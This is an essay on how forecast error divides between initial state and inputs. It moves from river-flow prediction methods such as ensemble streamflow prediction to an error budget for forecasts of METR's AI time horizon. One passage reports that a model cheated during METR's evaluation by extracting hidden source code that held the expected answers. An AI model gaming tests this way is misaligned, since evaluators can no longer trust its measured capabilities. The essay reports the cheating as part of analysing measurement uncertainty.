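S is the amount in the store and u is the input, both measured as departures from normal. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a departure that remains after each step. If φ = 0.9 per month, soil that is ten units wetter than usual will be nine units wetter after a month of normal weather.

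Applying the equation k times gives

S(t+k) = φ^k S(t) + φ^(k−1) u(t) + … + φu(t+k−2) + u(t+k−1)

The first term comes from the initial state and the others from inputs that arrive after the forecast. Suppose the inputs are independent of each other and have a constant variance σ_u². The variance V of the store then settles where V = φ²V + σ_u², so V = σ_u²/(1 − φ²). After k steps the first term has a variance of φ^(2k)V, while the total is still V. Therefore

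share of variance from the initial state = φ^(2k)

share of variance from the inputs = 1 − φ^(2k)

The table gives the initial state's share for three stores.

| Steps ahead | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 81% | 96% |
| 2 | 6% | 66% | 92% |
| 3 | 2% | 53% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 28% | 78% |
| 12 | almost 0 | 8% | 62% |

These percentages are also the skill, relative to a forecast of normal conditions, of a forecaster who knows the initial state exactly and nothing about the inputs. A slow quantity can therefore be predictable even if its inputs are not. With φ = 0.9, the initial state matters more than the inputs for the first three steps and less from the fourth. With φ = 0.5, the inputs matter more from the first step, so a forecaster should look for a proxy that gives early information about them. Measuring the store more precisely would add very little.

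The shares also depend on the forecast target. With φ = 0.9, the initial state accounts for 28% of the variance of the sixth value but 60% of the variance of the average over all six steps, because the average includes the early steps, when the store still resembles its initial state.

Real forecasters know the initial state imperfectly and may know something about the inputs. Let A be the skill of the starting estimate and B the skill of the forecast of the inputs' combined effect. If their errors are independent,

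skill = φ^(2k)A + (1 − φ^(2k))B

With φ = 0.9, A = 0.8 and B = 0, forecast skill six steps ahead is 0.23. Raising A to 1 adds 0.06, while raising B to 0.2 adds 0.14. One step ahead, the same increase in A adds 0.16 and the same increase in B adds 0.04.

So far the forecaster has known the true φ. Someone who thinks it is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will be wrong even with the exact initial state and inputs. After six steps, model error alone will produce a mean squared error of about 11% of the store's normal variance.

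The table doesn't apply if φ = 1, because the store then has no normal level to return to and its variance keeps growing. An error in the starting estimate stays the same size, while each new input adds to the uncertainty. In some systems, initial errors grow. Wood and Lettenmaier (2008), in *An ensemble approach for attribution of hydrologic prediction uncertainty*, contrast the atmosphere, where small disturbances often grow chaotically, with the land surface, where departures from normal usually shrink. Wet soil drains faster than normal soil, and dry soil loses its remaining water more slowly.

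### Ensemble streamflow prediction and its reverse

No river basin has a single constant φ, so hydrologists measure the division of skill by running two experiments on a computer model of the basin. One of them, *ensemble streamflow prediction* (ESP), is also a standard way to make real forecasts. Forecasters first run the model with observed weather up to the forecast date to estimate the current snow and soil moisture. They then run it forward from that estimate many times, using the weather that followed the same date in a different past year for each run. The spread of the results reflects only uncertainty about the weather after the forecast date.

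Wood and Lettenmaier added the opposite experiment, *reverse ESP*. They ran the model with the weather that actually followed the forecast date, but started each run from the snow and soil moisture on that date in a different past year. Nobody could issue such a forecast, because it requires knowing the future weather exactly.

To compare the two, let h(s, m) be the flow that the model calculates from the initial state of year s and the weather of year m. The model's own reconstruction of year s is then h(s, s). The three errors are

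ESP error = average of (h(s, m) − h(s, s))²

reverse ESP error = average of (h(s, m) − h(m, m))²

climatology error = average of (h(t, t) − h(s, s))²

The third error is the error from using another year's flow as the forecast. The ratio of each of the first two errors to the third is near 0 if the known part is almost enough for a perfect forecast, and near 1 if it doesn't help. For the store with memory, the ESP ratio is 1 − φ^(2k) and the reverse ratio is φ^(2k).

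Wood and Lettenmaier ran the experiments for 1979 to 1999 with four starting dates a year and lead times of up to about six months. The basin above Shasta Reservoir in northern California gets most of its precipitation in winter. In late October, after the dry season, its snow and soil hold little water in any year. For forecasts starting then, the ESP error was close to the climatology error at every lead time, while reverse ESP was nearly perfect, so a useful forecast would require knowing the future climate. For forecasts starting in the transition from the wet season to the dry one, initial conditions gave skill for up to five months, because much of the coming flow was already in the basin as snow and soil moisture.

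They found a different pattern on the upper Rio Grande in southern Colorado, which also has winter snow but gets more summer rain. There, knowing the initial state in late October greatly reduced the error for up to four months, even though the basin was also fairly dry. Late-summer rain varies from year to year, and so does the soil moisture it leaves behind, which feeds the small winter flow. In forecasts from late January, weather mattered more for the months up to April because it determined when the snow melted. By late April the melt was under way and the initial state was again very important.

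A constant φ can't reproduce this alternation. How much the initial state differs between years also matters. A store may keep its contents for a long time, but if it is nearly empty every October, measuring it in October provides little information.

### Differences between regions

*Seasonal hydrologic prediction in the United States* (Shukla and Lettenmaier, 2011) applied both experiments to 48 regions covering the contiguous United States, with forecasts starting on the first of every month between 1971 and 2003. The initial state generally mattered most in the first month of a forecast. In parts of the South, including the Tennessee and lower Mississippi regions, weather mattered more than the initial state for runoff at all lead times, year-round. In the mountainous West, the initial state dominated spring and summer forecasts for up to six months.

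They also forecast soil moisture, and the initial state dominated the first month of those forecasts in almost every region. This makes sense because soil moisture is part of the stored water, whereas runoff can respond quickly to new rain.

Much of the variation was related to a simple ratio:

κ = σ_w / σ_P

Here σ_w is the standard deviation, across years, of the water in the snow and soil on the forecast date, and σ_P is the standard deviation of precipitation over the forecast period. If σ_w is 120 millimetres and σ_P is 60 millimetres, κ is 2 and the initial state is likely to dominate. The ratio usually falls at longer lead times because total precipitation varies more over six months than over one. The store with memory has an equivalent ratio, φ^k / √(1 − φ^(2k)), which also accounts for the gradual loss of the initial state. For φ = 0.9, this ratio drops below 1 between the third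 and fourth steps, so the inputs matter more than the initial state from the fourth step onward.

Shukla, Sheffield and colleagues calculated κ for the whole globe in *On the sources of global land surface hydrologic predictability* (2013). In snow-dominated regions, κ was above 1 for at least the first three months of forecasts starting in January and April. In their ESP experiments, weather generally mattered more than the initial state for most of the year in humid equatorial and monsoon climates.

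In another global test, *Skill of a global seasonal streamflow forecasting system*, Candogan Yossef, Winsemius and colleagues (2013) ran ESP and reverse ESP at 78 stations in large basins, for lead times up to six months, to find the lead time at which the inputs begin to matter more than the initial state. They concluded that better snow and ice data could improve forecasts of high flows on Arctic and snow-fed rivers. But in some snow-fed basins, the start of the melt is so sensitive to temperature that better climate forecasts would help more. In monsoon basins, skill depended mostly on monsoon rain, except where snow and ice also fed the river. The water already in the rivers and the ground was an important source of skill in large basins.

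### Skill elasticity

ESP and its reverse compare perfect knowledge with no knowledge, but real forecasters are somewhere in between. They usually know a fair amount about the current snow, so reverse ESP almost certainly exaggerates their uncertainty about it. A water agency deciding whether to buy more snow sensors or better climate forecasts needs to know how much a moderate improvement in each would help. *Skill elasticity* measures this:

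E_initial = d(flow skill) / d(initial-state skill)

E_input = d(flow skill) / d(input skill)

An elasticity of 0.6 means that raising the source's skill by ten percentage points raises the flow forecast's skill by six points. For the store with memory, the formula for partial knowledge gives elasticities of φ^(2k) and 1 − φ^(2k).

Andrew Wood and other hydrologists estimated elasticities for 424 US watersheds in *Quantifying streamflow forecast skill elasticity to initial condition and climate prediction skill* (2016). They mixed each watershed's true initial state with its states from other years in nine proportions, from entirely true to entirely climatological, and did the same with the weather. According to *An Efficient Approach for Estimating Streamflow Forecast Skill Elasticity* (Arnal, Wood and colleagues, 2017), each of the 81 combinations required a 30-year hindcast for every watershed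 and starting month, which took millions of simulations in total.

If climatology has a weight of w in the mixture, the researchers count the skill of that source as 1 − w², so an even mixture has a skill of 75%. They found that improving the climate forecast could add more skill to the flow forecast than to the climate forecast itself. Initial conditions still often had the most influence.

Some of the amplification may come from the mixing. Every run contains the same fraction of the true weather, while the rest comes from other years and largely averages out. The average of the runs therefore follows the true weather closely, but with smaller swings. Wood and his colleagues scored this average by R², which doesn't depend on the size of the swings if calculated as a squared correlation.

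The effect can be large. In the store with φ = 0.9, knowing only the initial state gives an R² of 0.08 at twelve steps. Adding a quarter of the true inputs counts as 44 points of input skill and raises R² to 0.70, for an average elasticity of 1.4. The formula for partial knowledge gives an elasticity of only 0.92. A real climate forecast would probably do worse than the mixture because its runs often share errors that averaging can't remove.

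Elasticities also vary with the season and the length of the forecast period. *Using hydrologic prediction skill elasticity to quantify the benefits* (Wood, Hopson and colleagues, 2018) compares a snowy basin in the western United States with a humid one in the east. In the snowy basin, forecasts for December to February depended mainly on the initial state, while forecasts for the melt season depended strongly on the weather. The initial state dominated forecasts of the next month's runoff, but weather had more influence on the six-month total. In the humid basin, both the initial state and the weather mattered all year.

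The full calculation takes a lot of computation, so Arnal and colleagues tested two shortcuts on 18 catchments. Both need only the four extreme cases: ESP, reverse ESP, a perfect forecast and climatology. The first interpolates skill linearly between these cases. It almost always identified the more important source but often underestimated the elasticities, because skill does not change linearly.

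The second shortcut mixes runs from the four cases. If climatology is to have a weight of 0.25 in the initial state and 0.75 in the weather, about 56 out of 100 runs come from ESP, 19 from the perfect forecast, 19 from climatology and 6 from reverse ESP. The resulting elasticities were almost identical to those from the full calculation.

On the Crystal River in Colorado, which is fed mainly by snowmelt, three-month forecasts made at the start of most months gained more from a better initial state than from better weather forecasts. The exceptions were February, March and September, when better weather forecasts helped more.

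These results can change with the measure of skill. When Arnal and colleagues scored only the reliability of the forecast probabilities, which depends on their bias and spread, some elasticities were negative, possibly because better information narrowed the range of the forecasts without reducing their bias enough, making them overconfident. The reliability scores were also noisy, and the shortcut reproduced them poorly.

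### When the contributions do not add up

In the store with memory, the two shares always add up to 100% because the initial state and the inputs enter the equation as separate terms. In a real basin they interact. For instance, a warm spring releases far more water if there is a lot of snow. The table gives the flow for each combination of snow and spring in an invented basin where heavy and light snow are equally likely, and so are warm and cool springs.

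| | Cool spring | Warm spring |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 10 | 20 |
| Heavy snow | 20 | 50 |

The average flow is 25 and the variance is 225. If the forecaster first learns how much snow there is, the remaining variance is 25 with light snow and 225 with heavy snow, or 125 on average. So learning the snow level removes 100, and then learning the spring weather removes the other 125. If the forecaster learns the spring weather first, that removes 100 and the snow level removes 125. Snow therefore accounts for 44% or 56% of the variance, depending on the order. The amounts that each source removes when learned first add up to only 200 of the 225.

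*Analysis of variance* puts the missing 25 in a separate interaction term. The average flow is 15 with light snow and 35 with heavy snow, and the variance of those two averages is 100. The same calculation for cool and warm springs gives 100. The remaining 25, or 11% of the total variance, is the interaction between snow and spring weather.

The other solution is to average each source's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its *Shapley value*. In this example, the value is (100 + 125)/2 = 112.5 for both sources, so they share the interaction equally. Averaging is convenient when someone needs shares that add up to 100%, but a separate interaction term is more informative because it shows that some of the benefit will appear only after both sources improve.

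ESP and reverse ESP can also be used together to measure the interaction. In the example, both have an error ratio of 125/225 ≈ 0.56. The ratios sum to 1.11, and the 0.11 above 1 is the interaction's share. This works because every combination of snow and spring weather in the example is equally likely. In nature, snow and spring weather may be related, and resampling can then create combinations that rarely or never occur. Wood and Lettenmaier note that an error ratio can exceed 1 if the resampled combinations produce a wider range of flows than the model's reconstruction of the real years.

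Errors can also cancel. Suppose the forecaster overestimates the snow, which adds three units to the predicted flow, while a fault in the model removes two. The forecast is one unit too high, so its squared error is 1. Correcting only the snow raises the squared error to 4, and correcting only the model raises it to 9. Averaged over the two orders of correction, the snow contributes 3 and the model −2. The model's contribution is negative because its fault, on balance, compensated for the snow error. This can easily happen when modellers tune a model with biased data, and a better measurement can then make the forecast worse until someone retunes the model.

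### Isolating model error

The experiments described so far leave out model error by design. Wood and Lettenmaier compared their forecasts with the model's own simulation of each past year, run with observed weather, instead of with measured river flows. In this kind of test, called a *perfect-model* experiment, a run with the right initial state and the right weather has no error. With measured flows, model error would have affected both ESP and reverse ESP, and comparing the two would no longer have shown only the effects of the initial state and the weather. Shukla and colleagues also had a practical reason for this design, since long global records of soil moisture and snow hardly exist.

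To measure model error, a hydrologist runs the model with observed weather and the best available initial state, then compares the result with the measured flow. Suppose a real forecast had a mean squared error of 100. Rerunning it with the observed weather lowers the error to 45, and improving the initial state with data that arrived later lowers it to 30. When the corrections are made in this order, the inputs account for 55, the initial state for 15 and the model for the remaining 30.

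The 30 may include errors from other sources as well as faults in the model, because rain gauges miss some of the rain, the improved initial state is still an estimate, and the flow measurements have errors. If the model was tuned to the same past flows, the 30 can instead understate the model's faults, because its error in those years will be smaller than in future years. The hydrologist should therefore measure the error on years not used for tuning.

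The order also matters here, but averaging over the possible orders is harder because it would require running a perfect model with the wrong weather, and no one has a perfect model of a real river. A partial solution is to run several models and treat the choice of model as a third factor in the analysis of variance. This measures how much the models disagree, but not any error they all share.

Different models can give quite different estimates of how much the initial state and the inputs contribute to forecast skill. Candogan Yossef and her colleagues found in 2013 that winter snow dominated forecasts of the St. Lawrence River for up to six months. But Shukla and Lettenmaier had found that ensemble streamflow prediction forecasts from December to April were skilful for only one or two months. Both were perfect-model experiments, so each measured how long the initial state mattered in its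 own model. In *Skill of a global forecasting system in seasonal ensemble streamflow prediction* (2017), Candogan Yossef, van Beek and colleagues think that one or both models probably got snow accumulation wrong, but their comparison with measured flows did not settle the question.

### Potential and actual skill

*Potential skill* is a forecast's skill when judged against the model's own simulation, and *actual skill* is its skill against measurements of the real target. In *Global analysis of seasonal streamflow predictability using an ensemble prediction system*, van Dijk, Peña-Arancibia and colleagues (2013) calculated both for two-month forecasts of river flow between 1979 and 2008. They compared the forecasts with records from 6,192 small catchments around the world. Actual skill averaged 54% of potential skill, but was considerably higher in some regions and seasons.

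They could predict the actual skill quite simply, by multiplying the potential skill by a measure of how well the model had reproduced past flows. Correlations follow the same rule under one condition. Let F be the forecast, M the model's simulation and O the observed flow. If the forecast contains no information about the real river beyond what it contains about the simulation, then in a linear model

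corr(F, O) = corr(F, M) × corr(M, O)

If the forecast correlates at 0.8 with the simulation, and the simulation correlates at 0.6 with the observed flow, the forecast should correlate at 0.48 with the observed flow. Improving the model therefore helps most where potential skill is already high. The model in this study came from Australia, where its developers had tuned it on 160 small catchments, and van Dijk and colleagues had to add a simple treatment of snow. Even so, they thought the quality of the precipitation data was probably the main limit on how much of the potential skill the forecasts achieved.

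Actual skill can exceed potential skill. For example, a model that loses water too quickly will underestimate how long the initial state of the real river matters. More often, actual skill is lower because the real system contains something that the model leaves out. On the Nile, the initial state dominates in the model, so ESP has high potential skill throughout the year. But Candogan Yossef and colleagues found in 2017 that its actual accuracy was very low, because the operation of the Aswan reservoir strongly affects the flow.

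Reverse ESP has a related weakness: it measures the benefit of perfect inputs, which may be far better than any available forecast. In the same study of 20 large rivers, Candogan Yossef and colleagues replaced the resampled weather in ESP with real seasonal forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For low flows on the Amazon, this clearly improved the flow forecasts when they were scored against the model's own simulation, especially in the first two months. When scored against measured flows, they were no better than ESP and sometimes worse. Across all 20 rivers, the seasonal weather forecasts made the results worse more often than better.

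One reason is that the inputs have initial conditions of their own. *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (Vannitsem, 2023) used a simple model of the tropical Pacific to drive a model of the ocean and atmosphere at middle latitudes. Tropical temperature and the main mid-latitude variable had a correlation of 0.914, so anyone who knew the future tropical temperature could have predicted much of the mid-latitude variable's behavior. But the tropical model was chaotic. When Vannitsem added errors of up to 15% of the natural variability to its starting temperature, the mid-latitude forecasts became considerably less accurate at lead times of more than a year. Averaging several forecasts with slightly different starting values recovered some of the lost accuracy.

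## Where the error in AI capability forecasts comes from

METR's time horizon has no normal level to return to (φ = 1 in the store model), so an error in today's value stays in the forecast at full size, while an error in the assumed growth rate gets larger the further ahead the forecast goes. Most of the error should therefore come from the starting value in short forecasts and from the growth rate in long ones. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of forecast error by source for the time horizon, so the calculation below is only an illustration built from published intervals.

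### An error budget for the time horizon

Suppose a forecaster starts from METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 and moves it forward with the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and horizon. If H₀ is the measured horizon, g the yearly growth in capability and b the slope of the line, the forecast after t years is

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + bgt / ln 2

With H₀ = 12 hours, b = 3.69 and g = 0.55, the horizon doubles 2.93 times a year. It reaches 33 hours after six months and about 5,300 hours (more than two and a half working years) after three years.

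METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations if errors are normal, so the standard deviation of the starting value is

ln(66/5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.64

in natural logarithms, or 0.93 doublings. The 95% interval for capability growth, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a standard deviation of 0.056 units. Multiplying by the slope of 3.69 gives 0.21 in natural logarithms, or 0.30 doublings, for each year of lead time. The two errors are equal after 0.93/0.30 ≈ 3.1 years.

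This result assumes normal and independent errors, a slope of exactly 3.69 and an unchanged trend. Normality is a rough approximation, because the interval extends 1.2 doublings below the 12-hour estimate and 2.5 above it. The growth interval describes only how well a straight line fits past models, so it does not account for a later change of pace.

Pooling several models' measurements makes the starting value more precise. If each of n measurements has a standard deviation of σ, and a share ρ of the error variance is common to all of them, their average has a standard deviation of

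σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Four measurements as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 would cut the starting error from 0.93 to 0.46 doublings if their errors were independent. The growth error would then equal the starting error after about a year and a half. But METR runs every model on the same tasks, so the measurements must share some of their error. If half of the variance is shared, four measurements cut the starting error only to 0.73 doublings, and more measurements cannot bring it below 0.66.

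Including models with narrower intervals helps more. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks usually creates uncertainty of about a factor of two in either direction, a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. Averaging four such measurements that share half their variance reduces the standard deviation to 0.40 doublings. The forecaster has to project the older measurements forward to the present along the trend, but this adds an error of only 0.15 doublings over six months.

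Shared errors also matter less if the target is METR's next published figure. A set of tasks that overstates every model's ability will overstate the next model's too, so the error largely cancels. It stops cancelling when METR changes the tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November.

### The slope and the scatter

Letting the slope vary adds model error. For a line through n points, the relative standard error of the slope is

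√((1 − R²) / (R²(n − 2)))

Ho and colleagues fitted their line to roughly 15 models. If the line fits those models about as well as it fits the held-out ones, with an R² of 0.85, its slope is uncertain by 12%. That is 0.34 doublings per year of lead time, slightly more than the uncertainty in capability growth.

Individual models also scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of about 0.77 doublings under the earlier assumption about how much horizons vary. Part of this scatter is METR's measurement error, which is 0.51 doublings. Removing it leaves √(0.77² − 0.51²) ≈ 0.58 doublings for real differences between models with the same capability score. The table gives each source's standard deviation in doublings, and the totals come from adding the squares.

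| Source of error | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (Opus 4.6 alone) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Capability growth | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Slope | 0.17 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Scatter between models | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| Total with a pooled starting value | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

With the slope included, the errors that grow with lead time overtake the starting error after about two years instead of three. The 95% interval at six months runs from about 7 to 150 hours. The forecast looks better in terms of dates, since even the three-year error of 1.75 doublings is only about seven months of progress.

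The formula gives a horizon of 39 hours for seven months after Opus 4.6, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A news report later put Astra's horizon at about a working week. Because the standard deviation is more than one doubling, such a close match is mostly luck.

A forecaster can avoid the slope by extending METR's horizons directly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this for horizons of up to a working year. It resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting paths. As the paper acknowledges, these bands reflect variation across models and leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. They also reflect measurement errors that differ from model to model, because those scatter the points around the trend, but not errors that move all the points together. The bands are therefore probably too narrow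 as ranges for the true horizon.

### Why the starting value is so uncertain

METR has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, few remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours. The 14.5-hour estimate apparently predates a correction in March 2026.

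That correction removed a penalty on steep success curves, which METR had mistakenly included in its fit. The penalty made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and made growth look slightly too fast. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, which is small compared with the interval.

METR then tested other reasonable choices. Several of them changed the Opus 4.6 estimate by more than the correction had:

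| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 25–40% |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Falls by roughly 10–15% |

The fall on private tasks came almost entirely from five public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

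Extra successes on short tasks lower the 50% horizon because they make the fitted logistic curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and keep it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the 80% horizon rises instead, almost doubling to more than two hours.

The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because an unusually slow attempt can make a task look longer than it is. METR adjusts for this noise only very roughly, by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons change and extrapolating back to zero noise.

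Most of these alternative analyses lower the estimate, which gives a forecaster good reason to stay at 12 hours or start slightly lower. The published interval has its long tail on the upper side, so a forecaster who started from its midpoint on a log scale would begin at 19 hours.

Cheating can matter more than any of these choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

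| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes none of this uncertainty, because it is calculated using only METR's rule for cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Discarding these attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

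METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. In this case, the faster proxies were more trustworthy than the slow measurement they are supposed to predict.

### Difficulty and human time

All the calculations so far assume that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in the October 2026 reanalysis in which they found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

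The reanalysis replaces METR's straight line with a flexible curve that can bend but never slope downwards. One version also gives each task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of equal length need not be equally hard, and allows for similarities between tasks from the same family. The paper fits each method on four fifths of the task families and predicts success on the rest. Both flexible versions beat the straight-line baseline on all 12 measures used to score these predictions.

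Most of the improvement is for AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch adds little error to the starting value of a forecast made today.

It may not distort the slope much either. The reanalysis also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line apparently smooths over the flat stretch, so its published values behave much like general ability scores. A linear fit from the ECI to METR's figures can therefore work well even though the figures are not quite true 50% horizons.

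The larger risk comes from tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relationship should stay nearly straight for longer tasks, and warn that new flat or steep stretches could appear. The known flat stretch covers a factor of 15, or 3.9 doublings. If the relationship were equally flat between 30 and 450 hours, models might cross that range in a few months rather than the 16 months expected on trend. A steep stretch would slow them down. Either could put a three-year forecast off by several doublings, which is more than any entry in the budget. The 12% uncertainty in the slope does not cover this error because it applies only if the line stays straight.

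### Compute and algorithmic progress

Capability growth depends on *compute*, the amount of computation that developers use, and on *algorithmic progress*, which lets them get the same capability from less of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make both explicit. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, A the efficiency of the algorithms and E the compute used for experiments. The second equation means that more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A can grow at a steady rate only if its growth is λ/β times the growth of E. If C and E grow at the same rate, then

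growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies a constant γ. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon as well.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used compute. They do not consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line levels off slightly at the top.

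They then replaced the past growth of compute with OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. The delay is seven years at 80% success, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth to one month has to happen after the slowdown.

This forecast uses the older trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. If it instead doubled 2.93 times a year, starting from Opus 4.6, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in mid-2027, before any slowdown begins. The delay from slower compute therefore depends heavily on the assumed starting horizon and doubling rate.

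It also depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. They estimate that training efficiency multiplies by six each year, with a correspondingly wide range of one to 50.

If compute growth halves immediately and algorithms keep contributing 0.3 units a year, total growth falls from 0.55 to about 0.43 units a year, and the horizon is two doublings lower after three years. As the assumed contribution from algorithms rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from 3.6 doublings to 0.4. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which algorithms slow down too, the loss is 4.4 doublings. These differences are several times larger than the 0.90 doublings that the budget allows for capability growth at three years.

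Recent evidence from Anthropic points to an input that their main model leaves out, the use of AI in AI research. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing data inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that capability on Anthropic's own index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes around 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

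Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI now does a substantial part of that labour, the horizon's growth could speed up even if compute growth does not. The evidence is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the published report. METR also calls its 80% figure very uncertain, and the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

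### Which measurements would help most

A better measurement of the current horizon would improve six-month forecasts the most. If the forecaster starts from Opus 4.6 alone, halving the error in the starting value lowers the total error by 30%, while halving the errors in both growth and slope lowers it by less than 2%. METR could reduce the starting error by adding tasks that are near or above the current horizon and tasks that are harder to cheat on. Until then, forecasters can get a similar improvement by pooling recent models, which requires no new tasks. After pooling, the scatter between models makes up about 60% of the remaining variance, and forecasters can do little to reduce it before the next model exists.

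In a three-year forecast, halving the starting error lowers the total error by 11%, while halving the growth and slope errors together lowers it by 26%. Reducing the slope error is more valuable than reducing the growth error, but measuring the slope beyond 30 hours again requires longer tasks. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, and METR would have to find enough skilled people willing to spend a month on one task.

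The other priority for three-year forecasts is data on inputs. Developers could publish how much compute they use for training and for experiments, and periodically retrain a model of fixed size with their newest methods. The retraining would measure algorithmic progress directly, and a few years of results would show whether that progress slows when compute growth slows.

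## Why proxy forecasts understate extreme changes

The error budget for the time horizon assumes that models scatter around a steady trend. People who follow AI often care most about large departures from that trend, which come in three kinds. A *jump* raises the target once, and growth then continues at its old pace. A *change of trend* alters the pace of growth. A *rare value* is an unusually high or low reading, such as a river's level during a flood, in a series that soon returns to normal.

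Suppose a forecaster extends a trend with a doubling time of seven months. If the next model is one doubling above the trend, the forecast is immediately one doubling too low and stays that far off. If the doubling time instead falls to four months, the forecast is only 0.1 doublings too low after one month but 1.3 after a year. Measurement noise easily hides the early gap, so recognising a change of trend requires formal tests. Rare values are easier to study than trend changes when a long record contains earlier examples, but AI series are short and contain few examples of either.

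### How forecasts shrink large movements

Even a forecaster who uses a proxy perfectly will usually understate a large movement. Let X be the proxy and Y the target, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, the point forecast with the smallest mean squared error is

F = rX

The proxy has a variance of 1, so the forecast has a variance of r², which is R². The covariance of the forecast with the target is r × r, also R². For jointly normal variables, the average forecast on occasions when the target turns out to be y is therefore

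E[F | Y = y] = (Cov(F, Y) / Var(Y)) × y = R²y

Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 for their combined capability score. At that R², the average forecast for a target two standard deviations above average is only 1.7 standard deviations above average. At 0.62, their median R² for single benchmarks, it is 1.24. If the standard deviation of horizons across models is two doublings, as assumed earlier, these forecasts are too low by factors of 1.5 and 2.9.

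Large forecasts are also rarer than large outcomes. The target exceeds two standard deviations 2.3% of the time, but the point forecast does so only 1.5% of the time at an R² of 0.85 and 0.55% at 0.62. The relative gap widens at higher thresholds. At an R² of 0.62, the forecast exceeds three standard deviations only about a twentieth as often as the target does.

The forecaster hasn't made a mistake, because the target averages 1.24 when the forecast is 1.24. But a target of 2 is usually high partly because of factors the proxy doesn't measure, so the forecast can't account for them. Dividing every forecast by R² would make the average forecast for each target value equal that value, but at an R² of 0.62 it would raise the mean squared error from 0.38 to 0.61.

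For AI, the R² of 0.85 probably understates the problem, because it comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, whereas a surprise is a departure from the trend. In the earlier example of a perfect proxy with noisy measurements, the measured departures had a correlation of 0.36, so R² was 0.13. The forecast for a model measured one doubling above trend would average 0.13 doublings above it. Some of that gap is measurement error. A reading that far above trend tends to include a positive error, so the model's true departure would average 0.36 doublings.

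### Putting the extremes back

A *predictive distribution* assigns probabilities to all possible values instead of naming one. For the normal variables above, it is centred on F and has a variance of 1 − R². The probability that the target exceeds a threshold c is

P(Y > c | F) = 1 − Φ((c − F) / √(1 − R²))

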